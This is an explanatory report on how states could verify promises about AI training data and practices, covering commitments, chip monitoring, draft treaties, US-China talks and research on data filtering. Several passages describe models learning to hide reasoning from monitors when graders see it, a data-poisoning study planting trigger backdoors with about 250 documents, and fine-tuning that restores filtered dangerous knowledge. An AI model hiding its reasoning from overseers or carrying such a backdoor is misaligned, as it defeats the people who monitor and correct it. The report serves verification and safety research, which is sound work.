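# Verifying AI Training Data and Training Practices in International Agreements

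## What there is to verify, and who checks whom

Verifying AI training means checking whether the data and methods used to train a model match what its developer has claimed or promised. A government that limits its own AI industry under an international agreement will want evidence that a rival is doing the same, but neither will readily open its datasets, models or methods to the other. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, lists "data and training practices" among the possible subjects for verification. As far as the public record shows, no state has signed an agreement that provides for such checks.

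Suppose State A promises that no large AI model built on its territory will be trained on a defined class of data about dangerous pathogens. State B has made the same promise and wants to know whether A is keeping it.

The class needs a definition, and one candidate is the set of five Biosecurity Data Levels in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026). BDL-0 covers the great majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. BDL-1 covers sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the broad group of organisms that includes animals and plants. BDL-2 covers data on traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals, and BDL-3 covers data on transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion in viruses likely to infect people. BDL-4 covers variants that exceed known natural strains in the BDL-3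 traits. Bloomfield and colleagues designed the levels to govern who may obtain new data, and they call their examples preliminary, but a treaty could borrow them. A's promise would then become "no BDL-3 or BDL-4 data in any large model". Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea of limiting a narrow band of biological data and keeping most of it open.

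*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to monitor the chips that train large models. It calls the party being checked the Prover and the party that checks it the Verifier. A company probably did the training here, but A is the Prover because it answers for that company. The Verifier may be B itself, an international body or a third party that both states accept. Both states made the promise, so the roles reverse when A checks B. Shavit assumes that the Prover might gain from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant.

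### How a large model is made

A model is a very large file of numbers called weights. In each training step, the computer measures the model's errors on a batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces those errors.

Pre-training comes first and uses the broadest data. A text model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge corpus, and a genomic model learns the patterns of DNA in a similar way. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as examples of instructions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt (an episode). Training then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model generates the examples for this last stage during the run, so an inspector could not read them beforehand and would have to look at the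 tasks and the grader instead.

Developers routinely save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout a large training run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a training transcript as the data, the settings needed to reproduce the run (including random seeds) and the series of checkpoints. Anyone who holds a checkpoint can also resume training from it on other data, often at a small fraction of the original cost.

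### Four kinds of rule

A promises to exclude certain data from training. Some developers have already done this by choice. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the protein model ESM3 was trained without viral proteins, and the genomic model Evo 2 was trained without data from viruses that infect eukaryotes.

An inclusion rule requires developers to include certain data or a certain step in training. Shavit's example is a duty to give a model safety fine-tuning if it would pose a severe accident risk without it. Developers might otherwise avoid that cost for fear of competitors who skip the fine-tuning. A quantity rule sets an amount, such as a ceiling on the arithmetic operations in a training run. Rules can also be combined. Shavit sketches one that bars a model from scoring above Y on benchmark Z if it has had more than X operations of reinforcement learning on writing code.

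Training-practice rules govern how a model is trained, whatever the data. One such practice is to keep graders from seeing the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If graders reward or punish that reasoning, the model may learn to leave out what monitors look for. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in April 2026 that it does not train against written reasoning, with two exceptions. Filters with access to the reasoning had screened some fine-tuning data, and a technical error had let reward code see the reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error had affected two earlier models. If a treaty had required Anthropic to declare that it followed this practice for those models, the declaration could well have been false without anyone lying.

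Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an outside comment on the case, estimates that auditing 100 random samples of what the graders saw would probably have caught the error. If 8% of episodes are faulty and the auditor recognises a fault on sight, a random sample of 100 would miss them all only about once in 4,000 tries. But Redwood Research also describes an earlier incident that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, which the same audit would miss at least 99 times in 100.

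This makes exclusion rules hard to verify. A Verifier can allow a margin of error when checking a ceiling on computation or a requirement that most of the data meet some standard. A's promise allows no margin, since a small set of forbidden files breaks it. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say their proposals could cover a rule on 90% of a frontier model's training data but may not cover a rule on 100% of it. Choi and colleagues likewise expect any practical check to miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few data points.

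### Three claims behind one promise

A declaration is the Prover's own statement of what it trained, on which data and by which method. For B to conclude from A's declaration that A has kept its promise, three claims must hold:

- The declaration is true of this model.
- The declared data and practices obey the rule.
- A has left nothing undeclared.

Each can fail while the other two hold. Suppose A's developer trained a model on a corpus that included BDL-4 files, then deleted those files from the copy it declared. The declared corpus obeys the rule and A has hidden no other training run, but the model was not trained on the declared corpus. Choi and colleagues formalize this problem. The developer obtained weights W* by training on dataset D* but claims to have used a different dataset D. A valid test accepts an honest developer with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and, with probability at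 least 1 − δ₂, rejects any false claim that a developer could feasibly construct. Both δ₁ and δ₂ are far below one half. They add that their own methods do not yet provably meet this standard.

Suppose A declares every file truthfully and has no other training to hide, but some of the files are laboratory measurements of how well a human virus evades immunity. These are BDL-3 data, so the declared data break the rule. A may hope B overlooks them among millions of other files, or may sincerely dispute that the virus belongs to the class. Baker and colleagues call such a declaration "honest but non-compliant", and one of their examples openly lists prohibited biological sequences.

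The remaining failure is incomplete coverage. A may truthfully declare a model trained on clean data while engineers in another building fine-tune a copy of it on BDL-4 data. The declaration is still correct, but it doesn't cover the fine-tuning. Bloomfield and colleagues cite an experiment showing that fine-tuning can partly undo the exclusion of data from pre-training. Researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human-infecting viruses, which its developers had originally excluded. The model then became better at predicting sequences from such viruses that it had not seen, and at predicting variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity.

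A has promised not to do something, and the promise applies to every large model on its territory, so verifying it requires coverage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware measures for treaty verification, describes a design that uses hashes to identify the training data and an account of all the computing done to prove that something did not happen. Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared work into a search for hidden uses of known data centres and a search for hidden data centres.

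A Prover who wants to cheat will choose whichever claim B checks worst. If B would catch a false declaration or a forbidden file 95% of the time but an undeclared run only 20% of the time, B's chance of catching a deliberate cheat is close to 20%. Baker and colleagues make this argument in general form, but note that it doesn't account for a Prover who spreads small violations over several claims at once.

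### What a commitment fixes

B may want A to commit to a declaration long before any inspection, so that A cannot alter it later. Cryptographic hash functions offer an easy way to do that. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Under SHA-256, a standard hash function, a file containing only the word "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalized, the string begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first.

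Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a file's hash can serve as a commitment to its contents. In March, A's developer hashes its dataset and sends B the 64-character hash. In September, inspectors hash the dataset again, and if the two hashes match, the dataset is unchanged. *Training Witnesses* (2026), a scheme for proving how a training run was carried out, relies on the same property. It assumes an attacker can control the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage, but cannot find two inputs with the same hash.

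If B can guess a file's contents, it can hash the guess and compare the result with the developer's hash, so the developer adds a long random string before hashing and keeps that string secret until the inspection. For a corpus of a billion documents, the developer can build a Merkle tree by hashing each document, hashing the results in pairs and repeating until one hash remains. It can later show B a single document and prove, with about 30 further hashes, that the document was in the committed corpus. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for auditing training that a customer has outsourced to a provider, uses Merkle commitments and requires the provider to post them before a random draw determines which stretches of training the auditors will check.

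A commitment fixes the dataset without revealing its contents to B. The hash of a harmless corpus looks as random as the hash of one full of BDL-4 data. If A added no random strings, B could hash every forbidden file on its own list and look for matches among the hashes of A's individual files. It would find only exact copies, because changing one character changes the hash. A commitment also doesn't show that anyone trained the model on the committed file.

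Something else has to link the file to the model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) does this by running the training jobs on its own platform. It is a working system that records hashes of datasets and models so that a verifier can compare them later. So far it handles classification and regression on tables and images, which is far from the models a treaty would cover. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) applies commitments to a whole data centre. The Verifier hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out, and the Prover must later show that its declared work corresponds to that traffic.

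### Secrets on both sides

It would be easiest for B to read everything, but A will refuse. The choice and mixture of training data are trade secrets, datasets may contain personal records, and a government's own models may have been trained on state secrets. Anthropic removed some content about its training even from a report it chose to publish, including at the passage on the grader error, to protect intellectual property. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" in which a state may see verification as a threat to the security of its systems, because even basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal other strategic information.

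B also has secrets to protect. To search A's corpus for forbidden material, B needs a description of that material, which may itself be dangerous. A list of viral variants marked as more transmissible, for example, would be BDL-4 data. Giving A the list would spread data the agreement is meant to contain, and A could use it to disguise its files. But if B hides the list, A has to worry that the search is collecting more than evidence of compliance. Baker and colleagues suggest letting only a very small result, such as pass or fail, leave the place where the test runs. The Board describes an arrangement in which both sides review the test program and neither sees the other's inputs, but it doubts that existing hardware could protect such a test against every state.

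Much of the technical work on training checks has postponed the problem of confidentiality. Choi and colleagues assume a Verifier with access to the training data and weights who will keep them safe, and *OVIG* offers no privacy for the data during a dispute. Results from such settings show how well a check works after the Prover has disclosed its files, which is the step A is least willing to take.

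### Violations and bad rules

Verification establishes whether the agreement was violated, and deciding how to respond is a matter of enforcement. The two are separate in nuclear practice, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. In the pathogen case, B would also have to judge whether A's government knew what the company was doing, which a correct finding about the dataset would not settle.

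Even if A follows the rule, the rule may be inadequate. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that functional data, which measure what a virus does, are especially important for dangerous capabilities, but they also point out that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from permitted data, A could keep its promise, B could correctly confirm this, and A's model might still be able to help design a more dangerous virus. The right rule may also change with events. Bloomfield and colleagues want restrictions lifted for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because researchers then need to share data quickly. A file could therefore be forbidden one month and allowed the next, so B would need to know when A's developer used it as well as what it contained.

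## What proposed AI agreements would require of training data and practices

The detailed proposals for AI agreements come from researchers rather than governments. Most would limit or monitor the computing used for training, and only some would also set rules on data or methods. They focus on computing largely because a large data centre is harder to hide than a set of forbidden files, which fits on a disk.

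### Using chips to check training

Shavit bases his 2023 design on the fact that training a beneficial model and training a harmful one take the same data-centre hardware and may differ only in their code and data. He compares this with uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge can produce reactor fuel or bomb material. A Verifier who can only count chips can't tell the two kinds of training apart, so a state that fears one kind would have to restrict both.

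Shavit therefore proposes that the chips log occasional snapshots of the weights, and that the Prover produce a training transcript that accounts for each one. The Verifier could then establish how much computation a run used, whether its training text included code for exploiting security flaws, what share of its steps used reinforcement learning, and how the model scores on agreed benchmarks. An agreement could use this information to require reports on large runs, ban some of them, or make them conditional on approval. Approval might depend on stronger protection against theft of the model or more access for auditors.

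The design assumes that the most dangerous models will keep needing large training runs on specialized chips. Inspectors would also have to account for those chips, and by 2023 manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands, many without the security features the design requires. Inspectors would miss any run small enough to fit on unmonitored chips. Shavit excludes small-scale training, including the fine-tuning of existing large models, so his design wouldn't detect undeclared fine-tuning that could break A's promise.

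*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) has a narrower scope. It assesses ten methods for detecting unauthorized data centres and unauthorized training, such as a run above a set amount of computation. The methods include satellite images, energy monitoring, inspections and reports generated by the chips. An agreement can define both violations without mentioning training data. In the same year, Scher and Thiergart published a study of verification mechanisms at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers advanced AI an extinction risk. MIRI's later draft agreement cites the study as part of the basis for finding chips and monitoring their use.

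### Rules on models, data and code

Baker and colleagues (2025) return to Shavit's wider range of rules, covering models, data and code in any project that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. The purposes they list include safety and security, transparency, sharing the benefits of AI, military limits and international norms. One of their example rules would require developers to test how much each new frontier model widens access to weapons of mass destruction. If the tests showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to address it before deploying the model widely.

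They argue that much of the verification work is the same whichever rule states choose, so data rules are less of a special case than they appear. A Verifier has to find out which models, data and code a developer used, and can then run the agreed tests on them. If B had a trusted way to identify the corpus behind A's model, it could search that corpus for viral sequences now and for other content if later negotiations changed the rules.

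Baker and colleagues break the job into four subgoals:

- Developers produced their declared models and outputs in the way they claim.
- The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rule requires.
- The declared work accounts for all use of the known AI data centres.
- Nobody has hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could support a violation.

Checking a declared training run against a limit on computation would take B little more than arithmetic, but checking A's promise about pathogen data would require searching the whole training corpus.

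Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence to meet the four subgoals: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The last three, which rely on people, could begin with relatively little preparation. Until engineers make substantial progress on the technical layers, Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around them. After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, they found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet and nobody has tested them against a serious adversary.

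*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assesses whether states could verify several possible agreements. It deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, so that a positive finding doesn't depend on everything going well. The report concludes that states could verify many agreements without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment in new infrastructure. According to the report, checks on AI development and deployment in data centres appear possible within a few years if states make a serious effort.

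That is encouraging for agreements about what happens inside data centres, but the conclusion covers many kinds of rules. A state could be able to verify the size of every large training run some years before it could verify that none of them had used a forbidden file.

### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft text, and it focuses mainly on computation. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be built safely. Scher and colleagues think reaching that point could take decades.

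The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring by the coalition's authorities, and smaller runs need neither. By the paper's estimates, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the draft would have prohibited both.

Scher and colleagues chose computation because it depends on expensive, specialized AI chips that states can find. Frontier development needs thousands of these chips, and few companies can make them. The coalition would locate existing chips, gather them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. Monitors would first determine whether a group of chips was running an existing model or training a new one.

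A threshold on the number of operations is also much easier to define than a category of data. Two parties could argue for years about whether a particular measurement of a virus belongs in BDL-3, while a dispute over a threshold of 10²⁴ operations would mostly be about how to count them.

However, the thresholds are low enough to make chip tracking demanding. An Nvidia B200, a recent data-centre chip, can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At half that speed, 1,000 of them would reach the prohibited level in about five days, and a single server with eight would reach the monitored level in about a week. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for much larger projects. Running 2,000 of these chips for two months could produce more than 20 times the amount of computation MIRI's draft prohibits. Evidence that B could detect a project of that size therefore wouldn't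 show that it could enforce the draft's limits.

Computation is also only a proxy for dangerous capabilities. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce them, which is one reason the proposal sets its thresholds low. Better algorithms and data also let developers get a more capable model from the same number of operations. If these improvements continued, a fixed ceiling would permit more powerful models every year.

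For this reason the draft also restricts research. It would prohibit work that advances AI towards superintelligence, including some research into algorithms, and work that would make the agreement harder to verify. Like rules on training practices, these restrictions concern methods, but they govern what people may investigate and develop rather than how a developer conducts a particular run. The coalition would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and other means. A data centre leaves traces in power use and chip purchases, but a new training algorithm can begin as a few pages of notes, so checking the research restrictions would depend far more on what people were willing to tell inspectors.

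The draft agreement relies on keeping training runs small. A separate system overview from MIRI deals with data more directly. Developers would commit their checkpoints, and the data used to train them, to an independent body. This wouldn't by itself forbid any kind of data, but it would preserve evidence about what went into training runs.

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if states implemented it today, though new AI methods could weaken it. They accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

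### Oversight, proof and infrastructure

Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the subject together. In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that promotes international cooperation on AI safety, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by twelve of them (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They draw on earlier cooperation between the two countries and ask how broad goals for AI could become concrete, checkable claims. They present oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches.

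Oversight, proof and verification built into the infrastructure would give B different kinds of evidence about A's promise. Under oversight, agreed inspectors could examine the developer's records and question its staff. For proof, the developer could use cryptography to show that a committed dataset contains no match for a list of forbidden sequences, without revealing the dataset. With verification built into the infrastructure, the chips or the data centre would record what was trained. The cryptographic check would catch a few files that an inspector might miss, but it would give B no evidence about a training run that A had never declared.

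The mechanisms differ in maturity, and Shih and colleagues do not claim that states could adopt all of them now. They want more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies before anyone settles on particular arrangements. They also consider how the two countries could do research on verification tools that both would trust, since each would have reason to distrust a device designed entirely by the other's engineers.

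Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. According to the technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express article *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, these evaluators would have an employee's access, including continuing access to the systems used for training. Further controls would apply once a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. Zhao adds that China's current rules give no outside evaluator such a continuing role.

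An evaluator with such access could examine training practices that leave little trace in a finished dataset. In the Anthropic case, an evaluator who could read the reward code might have caught the error. But Amodei's proposal would have to change before a treaty could use it. An evaluator who satisfied A's government might not satisfy B's, and A would hesitate to give one of B's experts an employee's access to its leading laboratory.

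The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the provenance, or origin, of training data among the properties that states can verify now or soon. Its brief describes several means of verification, including software that keeps hard-to-falsify audit trails, hardware that attests to what developers did, and legal protection for whistleblowers. The Board notes that recent rules in the EU, the United States and China require developers to report on their own systems, but says these reports do not replace external oversight.

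Provenance is a more modest goal than A's promise because it concerns only the files that a developer declares. Provenance checks would help more with a rule that requires training on certain data, such as a particular safety dataset, because the developer then has to show that the data was present.

### Whether limits on computation are enough

Supporters of computing limits start from what states can realistically check. Scher and colleagues write for governments that do not trust each other, and want each to be able to satisfy itself that the other has no secret project. Chips can be counted, and a state that can account for almost all of them needs to know much less about what happens in its rival's laboratories. It would not have to read its rival's training data to stop a run of 10²⁵ operations, for example. This is a good argument if the danger comes from general models becoming more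 capable as training grows.

Computing limits work much less well for A's actual promise. Under MIRI's draft, a biological model trained with fewer than 10²² operations would need no approval, even if its developer had filled the corpus with BDL-4 data. Computing limits also miss many training practices. Letting a grader read a model's reasoning takes almost no extra computation, so a developer could break a rule against it while staying far below any limit. The underlying problem, as Shavit observes, is that good and harmful training may differ only in code and data. Lower limits would help only up to a point, because they would bring a great deal of harmless work under inspection before they caught every small run on dangerous data.

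Some people inside the industry want states to develop the means for either kind of rule. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, they called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research and development through international coordination. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering company Amodo, interprets the letter as a request for tools that would let both countries slow down without having to trust each other's claims. Amodo gives its own examples of what such tools might check, including a claim that a developer trained a model on agreed code and data.

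The letter asked for the ability to coordinate but did not set treaty terms. IFP's recommendations also put that ability first. IFP wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid capability gains and to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to jointly build technical capacity for verification. IFP describes this preparation as creating "option value" because it would give governments a choice later that they do not have now.

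Critics of early agreements doubt that the politics or the tools are ready. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, expect Washington and Beijing to need a long time to reach binding, verifiable agreements. They note that AI companies do not currently give either government the information needed even to exchange incident reports. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal agency for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart. China has stronger powers over its companies, but it spreads them across several agencies and has no specialized central body for AI safety.

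This is a serious obstacle for rules on training data. If A's government can't find out what its own developers train on, even its honest declarations to B would be unreliable. Domestic reporting would have to improve before an international agreement could work.

A second reason for delay is that the technical tools are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, whereas better tools would allow the data centres to reopen under supervision. If he is right, states could enforce a blanket ban on training well before they could enforce a highly selective rule such as A's.

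Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power in whoever runs the system. An article in Lawfare proposes using cryptography to protect the information. One side can run an agreed program on its private data and prove to the other that the result is correct, without revealing anything else. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly calls for tamper-evident records of which model a developer ran and what it did. Outsiders could check these records without learning anything about the weights or data.

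Cryptography can answer much of the objection about secrecy, but such a proof covers only the data that A feeds into the program. B would still need other evidence that A trained the model on that data and declared all its training.

The arguments against signing a detailed agreement now are therefore stronger than the arguments against preparing for one. Some analysts would still begin with much less. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", which it describes as modest and pragmatic.

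### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026 led to talks between the two governments. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the talks one of the summit's most important results. It also warns that rivalry over chips, talent and military uses leaves any discussion of AI safety vulnerable to worries about access, verification and each side's intentions.

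The leaders met again in Washington in September, and each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Neither quoted passage mentions verification, training data or any limit on how developers train models.

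Through an incident channel, each government would learn about some of the harm done by the other country's AI models, but perhaps nothing about how those models were trained. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one government might notify the other when an autonomous AI agent breaks into computer systems in either country. Each would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most that the present relationship can support.

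Preparations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, covered similar subjects. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports a speech on 10 November in which the US Treasury Secretary said both sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. This exchange could give the two countries shared terms for later rules, but it would not commit either country to follow the other's methods or to prove that it had done so.

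Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The dispute matters for verification because designs that start from chips would need Beijing and Washington to cooperate over the same hardware. In 2023, Shavit suggested a possible bargain in which the United States might be able to lift some of its controls if China could prove that it used imported chips only for agreed purposes.

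Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said it must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump, by contrast, said publicly that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* and reflected in the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He also called the technology "almost completely good" and said that "we have to be careful".

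Bessent announced the main result on AI the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports him saying that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person taking part. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so a military could comply fully while using models trained on any data and by any method.

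*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by the end of November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Straits Times reported that the leaders expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

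## Experiments on what a dataset's contents reveal about the model

A rule on training data assumes that the data shapes the model in the way negotiators expect, and that an inspector can tell from reading the data whether the developer followed the rule. Researchers have tested both assumptions, though rarely with a treaty in mind. To see what reading alone could achieve, suppose that country A lets country B read its developer's whole corpus, and that other evidence has already shown that this corpus produced the model.

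### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, ran the experiment closest to A's promise. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They trained one on the full corpus and the others on versions from which they had removed documents on biology relevant to weapons. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself.

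The filter used a list of key terms that another model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the unwanted topics, and it flagged any document containing two or more of the terms. The strict version removed every flagged document, which meant 8.42% of the documents in the main corpus and 9.36% of those in a smaller, higher-quality set for the last stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the smaller set and cleared almost half of them. The classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training.

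The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did worse on the biology questions, and scored no better than chance on them when they had to judge each answer separately instead of choosing from a list.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models about the unwanted topics by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the attack was small by a government's standards, taking about 17 hours on two chips and using about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that continuing for a few thousand more steps would cost very little. They expect obtaining good data to be the greater obstacle, since making the WMDP datasets and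 tests cost more than $200,000. A government with its own virology laboratories might already have the data.

The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. The team prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. An additional safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful text, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. A's developer could therefore train a model on a clean corpus and later connect it to a database of BDL-4 files without breaking the promise about training data.

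Anthropic found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The team trained pairs of models from scratch, one with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one with that material filtered out. Filtering reduced accuracy on harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over a guess. Performance on harmless tests did not drop significantly. The effect may be smaller than in *Deep Ignorance* partly because O'Brien and colleagues were willing to discard more data, deliberately removing too much rather than too little. Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training would restore the knowledge.

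The effect of filtering also depends heavily on whether whole documents or individual tokens are removed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Removing whole documents left their largest model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation, while removing individual tokens left it about as good as one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

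Rathi and Radford also recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from a corpus of English documents because a few of them quoted French phrases. A treaty that defined forbidden data by whole file or document could leave dangerous passages in otherwise ordinary papers.

Training a model away from dangerous material may work better than only filtering the material out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined ordinary training on a filtered corpus with gradient ascent, which shifts the weights in the direction that increases the model's errors. At one billion weights, the model then needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Gradient ascent normally runs on the unwanted text itself. If that was the case here, a literal exclusion rule would prohibit a method that makes the knowledge harder to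 recover. B also could not tell from the files whether the developer had trained the model towards them or away from them.

All these models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the teams tested stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien warns companies against treating filtering as a complete solution for models whose weights are public. He expects aggressive filtering to work for a time, then fail as models become more capable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unanswered question whether models can learn dangerous capabilities from permitted data.

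Excluding data appears to work better for limiting a model's knowledge than for limiting its behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models trained on it. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a model can be abusive or agree to a harmful request without having been trained on any particular text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrow behaviours, though researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to a model's capabilities. A's promise concerns knowledge, so it is one of the uses of an exclusion rule that seem more likely to work.

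Outsiders know little about how far the largest developers already filter hazardous material from their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) notes that OpenAI reported filtering hazardous biological material from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that such companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

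### How little data can matter

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each training corpus included 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

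A hundred poisoned documents were too few to create a backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, success also depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data. The backdoor in that test made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

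Random sampling would be a poor way to find such documents. In a corpus of a billion documents, B would need to sample about 12 million to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of the 250, and would then have to recognise it.

A's developer might not know about the documents either. Large corpora come mostly from the public web, where an attacker can post or alter pages. If B found a backdoor in A's corpus, it therefore could not conclude that A had put it there.

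The result has limited bearing on A's promise, because Souly and colleagues changed when a model does things it can already do, such as produce nonsense or answer a request, and did not show that 250 documents could teach it a difficult skill. Their documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted training on more than 700 times as much text about the missing subject. A few stray BDL-3 files would break A's promise but might hardly change the model. A few hundred documents with no biology could give the model a hidden behaviour that B would very much want to know about, without breaking any rule about pathogens.

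### Traits that pass through unrelated data

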